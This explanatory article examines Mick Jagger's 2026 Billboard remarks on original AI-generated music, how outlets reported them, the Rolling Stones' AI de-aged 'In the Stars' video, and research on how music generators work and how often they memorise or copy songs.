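# Mick Jagger's July 2026 remarks on original AI-generated music

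## What Jagger said and how it was reported

In July 2026 Mick Jagger, the singer of the Rolling Stones, told the American music magazine Billboard that people may make music with artificial intelligence (AI) as long as the music is original and they put something of their own into it. In the same answer, which is fewer than a hundred words long in print, he objected to people who use AI to copy his band. Within a day or two, other outlets had presented the answer both as approval of AI music and as an attack on it.

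Jagger, who was 82 at the time, has fronted the Rolling Stones since the band formed in London in 1962, and he writes most of its songs with the guitarist Keith Richards. The interview accompanied the band's album *Foreign Tongues*, released on 10 July 2026. Bernstein (2026), in *The Rolling Stones Announce New Guest-Filled Album 'Foreign Tongues'*, reported that the 14-track Capitol Records album features Jagger, Richards and the guitarist Ronnie Wood as the core members and includes the final recordings of Charlie Watts, the band's drummer until his death in 2021. Michigan Public's reviewer (2026) described blues as the album's foundation, alongside a little punk, a Chuck Berry cover and a reworked Amy Winehouse song. Most outlets count it as the band's 25th studio album, but Stereogum's *Mick Jagger Talks Olivia Rodrigo, AI Music* (2026) calls it the 27th, probably because the band's British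 and American labels released different albums in the 1960s.

### Some terms

A music generator is an AI system, such as Suno or Udio, that produces finished audio, including singing and instruments. The user gives it a written request, called a prompt, such as "slow country ballad about a closed factory, female singer, pedal steel guitar." Users can also supply lyrics or upload a recording for the system to work from.

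Generators learn to do this through training. Developers gather a very large number of recordings, usually with descriptions, and set the system a task such as predicting the next instant of sound in each one. Each prediction depends on a huge set of internal numbers, which a program adjusts slightly afterward to bring the next prediction closer to the real recording. After enough rounds, the system can produce new sound that resembles the recordings and fits a prompt.

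A voice clone is AI-generated singing or speech that sounds like a particular person. A system trained or adjusted on recordings of that person can, for example, give another singer's performance the person's voice while keeping the tune and timing. According to The Next Web's *Mick Jagger says AI is fine for musicians*, passable clones of living and dead singers have circulated online for a couple of years. Style imitation, by contrast, is new music in a band's recognisable manner that doesn't copy any particular song and often doesn't copy anyone's voice.

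In AI-generated music, the sound comes wholly or mostly from a music generator, while in AI-assisted music, people write and perform the music themselves and use AI for some tasks. Jagger didn't use these terms. He spoke of "music by AI", and it's unclear how much he meant to cover.

### The answer to Billboard

Joe Lynch of Billboard asked Jagger and Richards about AI and music in separate interviews. Billboard published the cover story on 16 July, and Stereogum reprinted both answers the next day. Jagger first said that neither he nor the band wanted AI to imitate him "vocally and instrumentally". He also did not want people "putting stuff out there" that could "sound exactly like the Rolling Stones", which he thought was "obviously wrong".

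Taken literally, this objection is fairly narrow. Jagger said "exactly", which clearly covers a clone of his voice over a close copy of Richards's guitar playing, but not a song with a faint flavour of the band. He was also talking about releasing music, so the objection does not cover someone who clones his voice at home for fun and then deletes the file. He probably did not weigh either point in the middle of an interview.

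Jagger then said, "If someone wants to make music by AI, go ahead." Some coverage narrowed this permission, which he gave to "someone": The Next Web wrote of musicians, and The News International's *Mick Jagger approves use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to explore music* (2026) wrote of creators. "Music by AI" also most naturally includes AI-generated music as well as AI-assisted music. His tone was tolerant, but he did not recommend that anyone make music this way.

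Jagger immediately added that the music "has to be original" and that "you have to have your own input and your own thoughts". Billboard printed a dash between those two clauses, which can be read in two ways. If the second clause explains the first, there is one condition, and music counts as original when its maker has contributed to it. If the dash only joins two demands, a song has to meet both, and it could meet one and fail the other. For example, someone might type a one-line prompt and get a song unlike anything they had heard before, with almost no input of their own. Someone else might work for weeks on words and melody with a generator's help and unknowingly end up with the tune of an old hit.

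In his last two sentences, Jagger discussed people who get AI to produce a whole song "from scratch, in the style of the Rolling Stones". He said, "If you were any kind of creative person, you wouldn't do that." This is a complaint about style imitation. He treated putting out an exact copy of the band's sound as wrong, but here he said only that people who ask a generator for a Stones-like song aren't creative, which he could think without wanting to stop them. It is also unclear whether "from scratch" or "in the style of" bothered him more. He might not mind somebody who wrote a Stones pastiche themselves and used AI only to tidy the recording.

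Jagger mentioned only his own band in both objections. Business Insider's *Mick Jagger has one rule for AI music* generalised them into the view that a creative person wouldn't use AI to imitate another. This is an inference, though a reasonable one, since he applied the conditions to everyone.

Business Insider also gave a slightly different wording that keeps Jagger's spoken hesitations. It probably comes from his video interview with Billboard, whose description of the video, carried by the website Gondola, lists AI in music among the topics. Here he opens with "You don't really want to be imitated by AI", which is milder and more general than the printed "I don't want". More importantly, between asking for originality and asking for input, he says "It has to be you". The print version lacks those words, which support reading his conditions as a single one centred on the maker.

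Business Insider reported two other remarks that bear on Jagger's "go ahead". He said that AI can produce great or terrible music depending on the input, which suggests that he cared about input partly because it affects quality. While talking about studio technology, he also said that "you've got to write the songs, you have to play them". He introduced that remark with "In my opinion", and he seems to have been describing how he thinks a band should make records. Applied to everybody, it would withdraw most of the permission he had given, because nobody plays the instruments on a fully generated song.

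Film-News.co.uk ran the headline *Mick Jagger open to 'original' AI-generated music*, followed by "Have your own thoughts" in quotation marks, which is not quite what he said. The headline writer shortened his clause about input and thoughts. Leaving out "input" makes the rule much easier to satisfy, because anyone who types a prompt has had a thought of some kind, while far fewer people have done much of the work.

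### Three meanings of "original"

Jagger did not define "original", and the word has at least three meanings that matter here:

- not copied from a particular work
- new to listeners
- coming from the maker's own thought

A song can easily have some of these qualities without the others. A new twelve-bar blues may copy no particular song and draw directly on its writer's life, but no listener will find the form new. A generator's response to a one-word prompt may surprise everyone who hears it, yet owe almost nothing to the thinking of the person who typed the word. If two songwriters independently write the same melody, neither has copied and both have done their own thinking, but the one who releases it later gives the audience nothing new.

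Jagger seems most likely to have meant that original music comes from the person making it, judging by his answer as a whole. His complaint about music that sounds exactly like the Stones loosely fits the meaning "not copied", although a new song in a cloned voice copies a singer and no existing song. That meaning doesn't cover his complaint about style, because a Stones pastiche from a music generator can imitate the style without copying any particular work. He must have wanted music either to be new to listeners or to come from its maker. His demand for "your own input and your own thoughts" and his spoken remark "It has to be you" both suggest the second. He may well have had no single meaning in mind, as people talking to journalists often don't.

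News outlets interpreted Jagger's use of "original" differently. Business Insider wrote that he asked for "something new". The Next Web wrote that the output must be genuinely the musician's own. The News International reported that he accepted AI in music that "sounds" original, which would let the listener decide, but Jagger did not use that verb about originality. The A.V. Club took "original" to rule out copying from anyone, and concluded that he had asked AI users to do the impossible.

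### Keith Richards's answer

Richards answered Lynch separately and did not give permission. "I'd rather hear something original," he said, adding that music "could do a lot better than just trying to copy itself". He called this simple stuff, "not Beethoven or Bach", and had no doubt that AI could do it, "but so what?" He wanted "new input" and less "copying and synthesizing". Surely, he said, there was enough originality around without having to copy nursery rhymes.

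The Needle Drop's *Mick Jagger believes AI music is fine* presented Richards's remarks as an echo of Jagger's views, but the two men share some vocabulary rather than a position. Jagger set a condition under which he accepts people making music with AI, while Richards stated a preference about what he would like to hear. Jagger used "input" to mean what a person puts into their own song, whereas Richards seems to have meant fresh material coming into music generally, which is closer to "new to listeners". Richards also assumed that AI could do the job and still saw no point in it, so a better music generator would not change his mind.

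Keith Richards had been slightly more open to AI three years earlier. In September 2023 he talked about how to listen to a record properly on the BBC Sounds podcast *Sidetracked with Annie and Nick*. Far Out's *Keith Richards says "superficial" AI can be "a tool or toy"* reported that he dismissed digital sound as "toy town", described AI as "even more superficial", and said he preferred vinyl because it gives you what is real. But he added, "It can either be a tool, or it can be a toy." He said most such things end up as toys, but that it depends on how people use them. He made the remark while complaining about recorded sound, so it is weak evidence of what he then thought about AI-generated songs.

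The following month, Matt Wilkinson of Apple Music 1 asked Richards what advances in AI might mean for the band's concerts. Rolling Stone UK's *Keith Richards expects there to be a Rolling Stones hologram show* reports that he said a hologram show was "bound to happen", and that whether he wanted one was "another thing". In 2026, the only use of AI he spoke well of was in music videos; the band had just used it to look younger in one. Far Out's *The Rolling Stones hit out at AI music* quotes him as saying "Put it in its proper place."

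### The headlines

The headlines about Jagger's remarks could give readers opposite impressions. On 17 July The News International reported that he "approves" the use of AI to explore music. The same day Rock 92.5, a classic-rock radio station in Biloxi, Mississippi, published *Mick Jagger Rejects AI Imitations* (2026). Far Out reported in its headline that the Rolling Stones had hit out at AI music. "Approves" is based on Jagger's words "go ahead", and "rejects" on his opening objection. Far Out based its headline on his closing line about creative people, but attributed it to the whole band when only Jagger had said it. Its article does report that he told people to go ahead.

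Rock 92.5 distorted Jagger's meaning the most. Its article leaves out that he would accept some AI music, along with both of his conditions. It also joins a remark about the band's video to his answer about AI, inside one pair of quotation marks. He appears to go straight from explaining that only the faces in the video were altered to saying that he doesn't want AI to imitate him, as if he were contrasting the two. He may well see it that way, but Stereogum prints the second part as the start of his reply to a question about AI and music.

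The friendlier headlines give different versions of Jagger's rule. The Needle Drop wrote that AI music is fine "as long as it is original", which keeps the condition of originality but leaves out the person's own input. Business Insider reduced the rule to "Make it your own", which keeps the input and treats originality as part of it. The Next Web wrote that AI is fine for musicians as long as it does not sound like him. That version would allow someone to contribute nothing and imitate another band.

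The Next Web also made Jagger's position sound stricter than his own words did. It reported that, for Jagger, a tool becomes "theft" once the software relies on someone else's catalogue, and it brought up the training of AI systems on recordings without the artists' permission. Musicians do fight over these issues, but Jagger did not mention theft, training, consent or payment in his answer to Lynch.

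ABC Audio's *Mick Jagger and Keith Richards talk AI, touring and more* (2026) has a neutral headline but then says the pair "aren't exactly on board" with using AI to make music. That is fair to Richards but too strong for Jagger, whose "go ahead" appears a few lines later.

On 5 July, Salon's *Rubbish, it didn't help at all* (2026) had called Jagger "no fan of AI", citing his remark to The Times of London about a chatbot's useless suggestions for an album title. Twelve days later he was reported as approving of AI, though there was no sign that he had changed his mind. He had told The Times how badly a chatbot did one small job for him, and he told Billboard what other people may do with AI. The two remarks are compatible, since someone can find a tool useless and not object to others using it.

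## What the Rolling Stones have used AI for

The Rolling Stones have spoken publicly about two uses of AI. A studio used it to put the band members' younger faces onto three other performers for a music video in May 2026, and in about 2023 Jagger asked a chatbot for album titles. Neither use produced any music, and according to Far Out, the band has never used AI in its songs.

### The "In the Stars" video

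The video for "In the Stars", a single from *Foreign Tongues*, is a deepfake, meaning AI-altered video or audio that gives a person someone else's face or voice, or their own from when they were younger. It shows Jagger, Richards and Wood as young men playing at a packed warehouse party, while the actress Odessa A'Zion wanders through the crowd. The band first showed it at the album's launch event in Brooklyn on 5 May, as Paste's *What we saw at the Rolling Stones album launch event* described, and it went online on 14 May.

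On set, Luca Arshad doubled for Jagger, Jonny Weber for Richards and Tyla Challenger for Wood. Deep Voodoo, an AI company founded by the *South Park* creators Trey Parker and Matt Stone, then replaced the doubles' faces. PetaPixel's *The Rolling Stones Use Deepfake Tech to De-Age Themselves in Music Video* reports that the company also turned the rapper Kendrick Lamar into O.J. Simpson, Kanye West and others in 2022 and made Billy Joel look younger in 2024.

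Nissim (2026), in *The Rolling Stones take a lead from Paul McCartney with "de-aged" video*, pointed out that younger versions of the band had already "performed" on animated billboards in their 2023 video for "Angry", and that McCartney had used a digital younger self in 2021. The French director François Rousselet made the videos for both "Angry" and "In the Stars".

Rousselet said in a statement in SHOOTonline's *Francois Rousselet Directs The Rolling Stones’ “In The Stars”* (2026) that he had to cast more than 100 musicians and dancers within a week, and that each musician had to learn the song quickly and perform it convincingly on camera. He thought the doubles mattered most. He said nobody would believe the younger faces unless the doubles could "truly sell the physicality of the performance".

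Earlier films suggest he was right to worry. AARP's *Embrace the Wrinkles! Why Hollywood Should Stop De-Aging Stars* criticized films in which actors with digitally smoothed faces still "moved like much older men", even in fight scenes. Using young doubles solves that problem, but then the star doesn't perform.

### How face replacement works

PetaPixel, citing The Hollywood Reporter, wrote that it was unclear exactly how Deep Voodoo made the faces. The job titles in the credits fit the usual four-stage method.

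To make a young Jagger, the team first collects film and photographs of him from the right years, with as many angles, expressions and kinds of light as possible. Software finds the face in each picture, crops it, and turns and scales it so that the eyes and mouth land in about the same place. Somebody then throws out the bad pictures, since old concert film is often grainy and a singer tends to have a microphone in front of his mouth. The team prepares pictures of the double in the same way, which is easier because it can use the new footage.

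The next step is to train a model. A common design has an encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to a fairly short list of numbers, and two decoders, which each redraw a face from such a list. One decoder is trained only on pictures of the young Jagger and the other only on pictures of the double. As with a music generator, many small adjustments bring each redrawn face closer to the real picture. Because both decoders use the same encoder, its numbers come to describe things that any face can have, such as a tilted head or an open mouth. The features that distinguish Jagger's face are stored mostly in his decoder.

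In the third stage, the swap, the system encodes a frame showing the double and passes the resulting numbers to the decoder trained on Jagger's face. The decoder produces a young Jagger with the double's expression, facing the same way. The system repeats this for every frame in which the face appears. At the usual 24 frames a second, one minute of film takes 1,440 swaps for each face.

The face swap produces only a patch of face, which compositors have to fit into the shot. They match its colour, grain and blur to the surrounding film, hide the join along the jaw and hairline, and correct frames where the face flickers or slips. Anything that passes in front of the face makes this harder. A'Zion licks Jagger's cheek at one point and later puts a cigarette between Wood's lips. An ordinary swap might smear or erase the tongue and the cigarette, so somebody probably had to cut them out of the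 original footage and lay them back on top.

SHOOTonline's credits for the video list 18 people under Deep Voodoo alone. Tomas Hajka is credited with "Mick Jagger AI", Jeff White with "Keith Richards AI" and Paul Shales with "Ronnie Wood AI", so each face seems to have had its own specialist. There are also six compositors and an "AI data wrangler", who presumably looked after the old pictures. Another company, Black Kite Studios, supplied a colourist and more effects staff. The list also includes the people any video needs, among them a director of photography, two costume designers and several editors. With this many people involved, the video can't have been made just by typing a request. The credits don't include hours worked, so nobody can tell from them how much labour AI saved.

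### Which Stones are they?

Journalists who dated the de-aged faces by eye gave estimates from roughly 1968 to about 1981. The Next Web said roughly 1968, MediaPost's *Rolling Stones Engage AI Deepfakes To De-Age Band In Latest Music Video* said the 1970s, and PetaPixel said the late 1970s. Cashmere (2026), in *The Rolling Stones Unveil AI Powered 'In The Stars' Video*, also said the late 1970s but mentioned the era of *Tattoo You*, a 1981 album.

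Jagger probably gave the earliest date when he told Billboard that the performers were real musicians who "look a bit like The Rolling Stones in 1968". He was describing the musicians themselves, though, and may not have meant to date the faces Deep Voodoo gave them. The line-up also counts against 1968. Wood joined the band only in 1975, so Digital Camera World's *The Rolling Clones?* settled on the mid-1970s. Deep Voodoo could have given each man a face from a different year, but if the video shows one real period, the second half of the 1970s is the best guess.

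### Jagger's defence and his critics

Jagger defended the video by saying that AI had changed very little in it. "It's only the faces of the musicians that are different," he told Billboard, as quoted by Far Out. He said the musicians were "not fake people in a fake room" and were really playing together.

The credits and Rousselet's account support what Jagger said about the people and the room. But "only the faces" slightly understates the substitution, because the bodies aren't the band's either. Jagger is about as famous for how he moves as for how he looks, and in the video Arshad imitates his stage manner, with an AI-generated face added. The performers may well have played along on set, but viewers presumably hear the Stones' own recording.

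Richards was pleased with the picture of his younger self and wished he still looked like that. He also called it "a cartoon of me, younger". That is a fairly good defence, because nobody mistakes a cartoon for a record of what happened, but it is weaker here because Deep Voodoo tried to make the picture lifelike.

Some critics would have preferred to see the real band members. In *In Defense of Mick Jagger's Wrinkles*, Spitznagel (2026) admired Jagger's 82-year-old face and thought that showing it would have been "stranger, braver" and much more rock 'n' roll. He accepted that the video was a fantasy and that the band could do as it liked, but it bothered him that the Stones had joined in the general habit of telling people that their faces are the wrong ones. He also noted that the band members hadn't been in the room. Most of the YouTube comments he saw were delighted, though one viewer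 wrote, "I prefer videos where the real Stones perform the song."

Far Out's *The Rolling Stones just destroyed decades of credibility* was much angrier. It described the faces as unsettling, called the technique "cheap and lazy", and said fans had only ever wanted to see the band itself. "Lazy" is hard to reconcile with the credits. The article also accused Richards of inconsistency because he had said "I like real" in 2023, but he was talking about vinyl records, and that preference doesn't conflict with enjoying a silly video. The complaint that the band was living off its past is stronger. Jagger's point about the faces doesn't answer it, because the young faces were the whole idea of the video.

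It is unclear how many people felt this way. Pulsar's *The Rolling Stones used AI, and nobody cared* (2026) reported little backlash on social media. Pulsar, which analyses online audiences, attributed this to the goodwill the band had built up, the appeal of the nostalgia, and the use of AI in the video rather than the song. Some users did find the faces uncanny, with "dracula" and "fangs" among the keywords. However, the article gives no count of posts, and the reasons are Pulsar's interpretation. Pulsar hasn't shown that the same audience would object if the Stones used AI in a song.

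### What the band's consent settles

A Digital Camera World writer who is critical of generative AI disliked seeing other people's likenesses on Lamar's face. He minded the Stones' video less, partly because the three men knew what was being done to their faces and partly because real people had designed and performed everything around them.

Jagger told Billboard that he doesn't want AI to imitate him, yet two months earlier he had released a video in which it did. That isn't hypocritical if he objects to strangers using his likeness without his consent. The Next Web wrote that the band presents the video as a choice it made and controlled. That argument is sensible, but in the remarks Far Out quotes, Jagger talked about how little AI had changed and didn't mention whose decision it was.

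The three men could consent only for themselves. Broadcasters and film companies often own old film of rock bands, and a singer's consent to the use of his face doesn't include permission to copy that film. Deep Voodoo may have licensed everything it needed. The three also couldn't consent for Charlie Watts, who isn't digitally recreated in the video. A series of drummers takes his place. Digital Camera World interpreted this as a mark of respect but said it was guessing.

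PetaPixel recalled a dispute over *Here*, a film that used footage of Robin Wright at 19 to make her look young at 58. Critics feared that studios would keep using younger versions of stars and give fewer parts to younger actors. "In the Stars" only partly fits that concern. It employed three young performers and credited them, but viewers never see their faces.

Consent doesn't affect whether the video is any good. Spitznagel could know that Jagger had agreed to it and still prefer to see his wrinkles.

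Jagger evidently didn't welcome AI in all of the band's visuals. Far Out reported his saying that he "made sure" no AI went into the album cover. The artist Nathaniel Quinn painted it, and according to Arab News' *Inside the Rolling Stones’ exclusive new album event* (2026), he described it as a mixture of the band members' faces. The Stones therefore commissioned altered faces from both an AI company and a painter for the same campaign.

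### The album titles

An interviewer from Culture, the magazine of The Sunday Times, asked Jagger whether the Rolling Stones would use AI to write songs. According to IANS's *Mick Jagger turned to AI to find album title* (2026), he called AI "a whole other conversation" and said he had used it only once, while looking for a title for *Hackney Diamonds*, the band's 2023 album. Other outlets credited the remarks to The Times of London, probably because it is The Sunday Times's sister paper.

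The band couldn't agree on an album title, so Jagger gave the AI his list of 12 and asked for more. He said it "came back with such rubbish, it didn't help me at all", and that "we never used any of them". He may have meant only the AI's suggestions, or his own 12 as well.

He said AI "can unstick you" because you look at its suggestions and think, "Mine are loads better than yours". He added, "It gives you confidence." He seems to have meant that he didn't find the titles usable, but reading them made him surer of his own.

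Jagger gave the AI a list, rejected its reply and relied on his own judgement throughout. The Next Web exaggerated this by describing AI as a confidence prop "as much as a collaborator" for a blocked writer, though Jagger hadn't described a collaboration. By his account, nothing from the AI reached the album, so the case doesn't show what he would think of a songwriter who kept one of its suggestions.

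The test is also old. Jagger placed it "at the beginning of AI", and the band announced the album's title in September 2023, so he must have used a system from 2023 or earlier. A current system might suggest better titles, or at least a longer list of plausible ones. But the band couldn't agree on any of the titles it already had, so a longer list might not have helped.

Five days after IANS's report, the gossip site Radar Online presented the story as a scandal. In *AI Can't Get No Satisfaction!*, Tinney (2026) wrote that fans had "mauled" Jagger for using AI to write the band's latest project, but the article itself shows that he had asked AI for titles for an album from 2023. Some fans no doubt complained, but the article's evidence for a "wave of horrific trolling" is an unnamed music industry source, which is very weak evidence.

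### Studio technology

In the Billboard interview, Jagger also talked about recording equipment, which he has watched change for more than sixty years. Business Insider reported that he recalled mixing a track took several people before computers entered studios in the late 1970s. Mixing means setting the level and tone of each recorded part and combining the parts into the finished track. On an older mixing desk, engineers had to make many changes by hand while the tape ran, and if one missed a cue, they might have to start again. A computer can store those changes and repeat them.

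Jagger said that "if you're clever", you can use "that technology" to "make boring things go quicker". Business Insider applied this to AI, but in the printed quotation it comes straight after his remarks on studio computers, so he may have meant recording technology in general. That would naturally include AI, since Business Insider also reported that he sees AI as the latest step in the history of recording technology. He didn't say which boring things he had in mind.

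Jagger drew the line at the creative work. He said that you have to write the songs and play them, "and you play them live", but immediately added that he had been overdubbing since 1965 and that it was "not new". Overdubbing means recording a new part while listening to parts already on tape. A singer can add a harmony to his own lead vocal, or a guitarist can replace a solo after the rest of the band has left. So "live" seems to mean playing together in the studio, with repairs and additions afterwards.

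The comparison with overdubbing supports some uses of AI better than others. Overdubbing let musicians record their parts at different times, but somebody still had to play every part. Musicians also still perform every part when AI removes hiss from a vocal or sorts through forty takes, but not when a music generator supplies the guitar solo. Musicians got used to overdubbing, but that is a weak reason to expect them to get used to generated solos, and Jagger didn't make that argument.

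*Foreign Tongues* fits his description fairly well. MediaPost reported that the band made it in less than a month at Metropolis Studios in London, with a bassist, a keyboard player and a drummer alongside the three members. Paste reported that four of the tracks use recordings of Watts from 2020 and 2021, so the band didn't need AI to imitate his drumming.

### Avatar concerts

A digital concert would go much further than the video. The best-known example is *ABBA Voyage*, which opened in London in 2022. Digital versions of the four singers, looking as they did in the 1970s, appear on an enormous screen while a live band plays. Cashmere reported that Jagger had earlier said he hadn't seriously considered anything similar. The article doesn't quote him or date the remark, so he may have been ruling it out or just saying that he hadn't thought about it yet. Richards expected a hologram show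 to happen sooner or later.

"In the Stars" is weak evidence about which of them is right, because a band can joke about its age in one video without wanting a younger version of itself to tour.

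## Whether a system trained on old songs can make an original one

The A.V. Club called Jagger's condition impossible because, its writer argued, a music generator works by "chopping and screwing" existing music, so everything it makes "is copying somebody", even if that somebody isn't Jagger or Richards. ("Chopped and screwed" is a Houston style of remixing in which a DJ slows a record down and cuts it up.) The piece was mostly a joke, but plenty of people hold the view in earnest. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

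1. Every music generator learns from existing music.
2. A system that learned from existing music can only rearrange pieces of it.
3. Rearranging pieces of other people's music is copying them.
4. Music that copies somebody isn't original.

If all four claims are true, nobody can meet Jagger's condition with a generator, however much thought they put in.

The first claim is very nearly true, because everything people normally mean by AI music comes from systems trained on recordings. The closest thing to an exception is *PopMelodyGen* (2026), which first trained its system on melodies that a program had written from general musical rules, without using any existing pop tunes. But it then adapted the system with a small licensed collection of real pop, and the system writes melodies rather than finished audio.

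The second claim is the one to look at hardest, since it depends on what actually happens inside a generator.

### How a generator makes a song

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains the process with MusicGen, a 2023 system whose design is public.

The first step is compression. A digital recording is a list of numbers, with 32,000 for each second of sound at the quality MusicGen uses. A program called a codec splits the list into frames of 640 numbers, or 50 frames a second, and represents each frame with four codes, each from a table of 2,048 entries. A second of music therefore becomes 200 codes, and a 30-second clip becomes 6,000. Each code takes 11 bits to store, so a second of music takes 2,200 bits, compared with 512,000 for the uncompressed sound at the usual 16 bits per number.

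The first of the four codes describes the frame roughly, and the other three correct it. Suppose a frame were just the number 7.3. If the first table offered 0, 5 and 10, the codec would pick 5, leaving 2.3. It would then pick 2 from a second table of whole numbers from 0 to 4, leaving 0.3 for the next table. Real frames are lists of many numbers, but the codec picks the nearest entry and passes on the remainder in the same way.

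Next, a model learns which codes tend to follow which. Given the codes so far and a description of the music, it gives every entry in the table a probability of coming next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the recording and calculates a penalty for each code. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the code that came next in the recording. It is about 2.3 if p was 10%, and about 0.7 if p was 50%. Training gradually lowers the total penalty.

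Many newer systems use diffusion instead. The codec turns a clip into continuous numbers rather than entries from a table. During training, a program adds random noise to these numbers, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make new music, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, revising the whole clip at each step instead of generating it from beginning to end. Some recent song generators combine the two methods. One model generates codes that outline the song, and another uses diffusion to fill in the sound.

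Text steers all of this through an encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that the music model can use. One such encoder, MuLan, learned from 44 million recordings to give a piece of music and its description similar numbers. A diffusion system often makes each prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

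Setting w above 1 makes the music fit the prompt more closely, but it also makes the results less varied, so a user may get something close to what everybody else got.

The system produces music partly by chance. If a model gives three codes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it draws one at random with those odds, and the choice affects everything after it. In a diffusion system, the chance lies mostly in the starting noise. This is why the same prompt can give two different songs. Finally, a decoder turns the codes or numbers back into sound.

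The system never fetches a recording and cuts a piece out of it during this process. It constantly reuses the table entries, but each describes about a fiftieth of a second of sound, so reusing them is more like reusing letters than sentences. "Chopping" is therefore the wrong word for how the system works, though it could still describe some of the results.

How closely this account fits the best-known products is also unclear. Suno and Udio released song generators without technical reports, as Modrzejewski and colleagues note, so outsiders don't know which of these designs they use, how large the models are, or exactly what data went into training. Secrecy about training data is common. In 43 of the 105 entries in the tutorial's comparison tables, the developers hadn't identified a public or licensed source. MusicGen's developers, by contrast, reported using about 20,000 hours of licensed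 music and named its sources.

Suno admitted in court that it built its models by showing the program millions of recordings "to derive statistical insights", according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). That fits the process described above, though Suno is defending a copyright case and so has a reason to avoid words that suggest copying.

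### Memorisation

A trained system can sometimes reproduce part of a particular recording or song, which researchers call memorisation. It can do this without a stored audio file if its internal numbers make one sequence of codes overwhelmingly likely.

A model with good general knowledge of how music goes will almost never reproduce a recording by accident. One second of music in MusicGen's format is 200 codes. If a model gave every correct code a probability of 50%, which would be very good prediction, its chance of drawing all 200 correctly would be about 1 in 10^60. At 99% per code, the chance is about 13%. Slightly different codes can sound the same, so a recognisable copy is somewhat easier to get than these figures suggest, but the model still has to give the right code a probability close to 100% at every step. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) similarly describes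 memorised text in language models as the result of probabilities so distorted that only the next piece of the training data stands out.

The same work reports that larger language models memorise two to five times as much as smaller ones of the same family, and that repetition in the training data greatly increases memorisation. Small training sets also increase it, an effect that Modrzejewski and colleagues cite in audio diffusion models too. Repetition is a particular concern for music because a huge hit probably appears many times in a large collection, on the album, on compilations and in live versions. The songs people would recognise most easily may therefore also be the ones a generator is most likely to have memorised.

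No music generator could memorise everything it is trained on. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system, was trained on more than five million hours of audio, and the model that plans its songs has about three billion internal numbers, or roughly one for every six seconds of audio. Most of that audio can survive only as general patterns, but the model still has plenty of room to memorise a few thousand famous choruses.

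### Telling a copy from a resemblance

Researchers look for memorisation by comparing generated music with the training data, scoring each pair for similarity, and examining the pairs above some threshold. The results depend heavily on what the score measures.

*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) scores the similarity of two melodies by counting the notes that must be changed, added or removed to turn one into the other, dividing that count by the melody's length, and subtracting the result from 1. Another common test counts how many codes match at the same position in the two recordings, rather than comparing melodies.

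Suppose a training song has the ten-note hook E G A B A G E D E G, and a clip counts as suspicious if it scores 0.8 or more on either test. The table shows four generated clips. The figures are invented, except for the first three clips' edit scores against this hook.

| Generated clip | Matching sound codes | Melody score, closest song | Melody score, next closest song |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hook, sounding just like the record | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
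| The hook with a new singer and its ninth note changed to D | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A G E G D E A G A E, on the same scale and in the same style | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A stock blues bass line, newly played | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both tests catch the first clip, which is an exact copy of a recording. Only the melody test catches the second, because a different voice changes nearly all the codes, even though anyone who knew the song would recognise the tune at once. The third clip shares a scale and a general style with the original, but it would take seven edits to turn one tune into the other. If a researcher lowered the threshold to 0.3 as a precaution, the test would flag this clip and much of the blues.

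The fourth clip shows why a high score isn't enough to identify copying. It matches two songs perfectly because its bass line is so common. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* addresses this by comparing an output with the two closest training melodies. If the output is extremely close to one and clearly different from the rest, the system has probably reproduced that one.

The second kind of clip, a disguised copy of an existing tune, is the hardest to detect and probably matters most to songwriters. *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026) treats detecting these copies like recognising cover versions, and provides 350,654 comparisons, built with disguised copies, for testing detectors. The researchers had to construct the cases because so few real ones have been legally settled.

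Human listeners can help judge how alike two pieces of music are. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026), 83 experts judged 300 sets of three clips, half of them AI-generated, for similarity in five separate musical attributes. The experts agreed to a measurable degree, so a judgment that two clips are alike in one attribute isn't just one person's impression. But no similarity score can determine how alike two songs must be for one to count as a copy.

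### How often generators copy

A careful recent audit found very little copying. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested MixAudio, which generates single instrument parts from recordings that the user supplies. They generated 994 parts, half of them from exactly the inputs the system had received for a track during training, which should make memorised output most likely. Four search programs compared the results with the training data and flagged 171 parts, and three people listened to each of those.

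The listeners confirmed 32 matches. In 31 of these, the matching recording was a second copy of the one the user had supplied, so the likeness may have come from the input and not from memory. That leaves one clear case of a memorised recording, or about 0.1% of the parts. The system reproduced that recording in all eight further attempts with the same inputs, but in none of eight attempts after the researchers removed the accompaniment from the inputs.

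The figure for generators in general is probably higher than one in a thousand. The listeners heard only the parts that a program had flagged, so they may have missed other copies. The audit left out bass and drums, and the system doesn't generate vocals or accept lyrics, which are very effective at prompting generators to reproduce memorised songs. The listeners were also among the paper's authors, most of whom work for the company that makes MixAudio.

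The audit also casts doubt on earlier, more reassuring results. Kim and colleagues tried older detection methods on the same 171 parts. CLAP, a widely used program for comparing audio, found only one of the 32 matches because it responds mainly to the kind of sound and much less to the notes. A test modelled on the one MusicGen's developers had used, which requires 80% of the codes to match, flagged four parts, all wrongly. Four of six earlier audits of music generators relied on methods like these. An audit that finds nothing with such methods rules out little beyond near-perfect replays.

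*Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lyrics alone can lead a music generator to produce something resembling the original song. The researchers gave the open generator ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, without naming the artist or style. They then used a program designed to recognise cover versions to compare each generated song with all 2,000 originals. The song that supplied the lyrics was among the ten closest matches in 5.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. When the researchers switched off the part of the system that writes a description of the music from the lyrics, the figure fell to 2.2%.

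That is far above chance, but it isn't a count of copies, since a song can be among the ten nearest of 2,000 without being very near. Some of the likeness may also come from the lyrics, because two settings of the same words tend to share phrase lengths and stresses. ACE-Step's developers haven't documented its training data, so nobody can confirm which of the songs it learned from. The researchers listened informally to some of the best matches and heard clear resemblances in the music and structure, often with the wrong kind of voice or different instruments, as in the second clip in the table.

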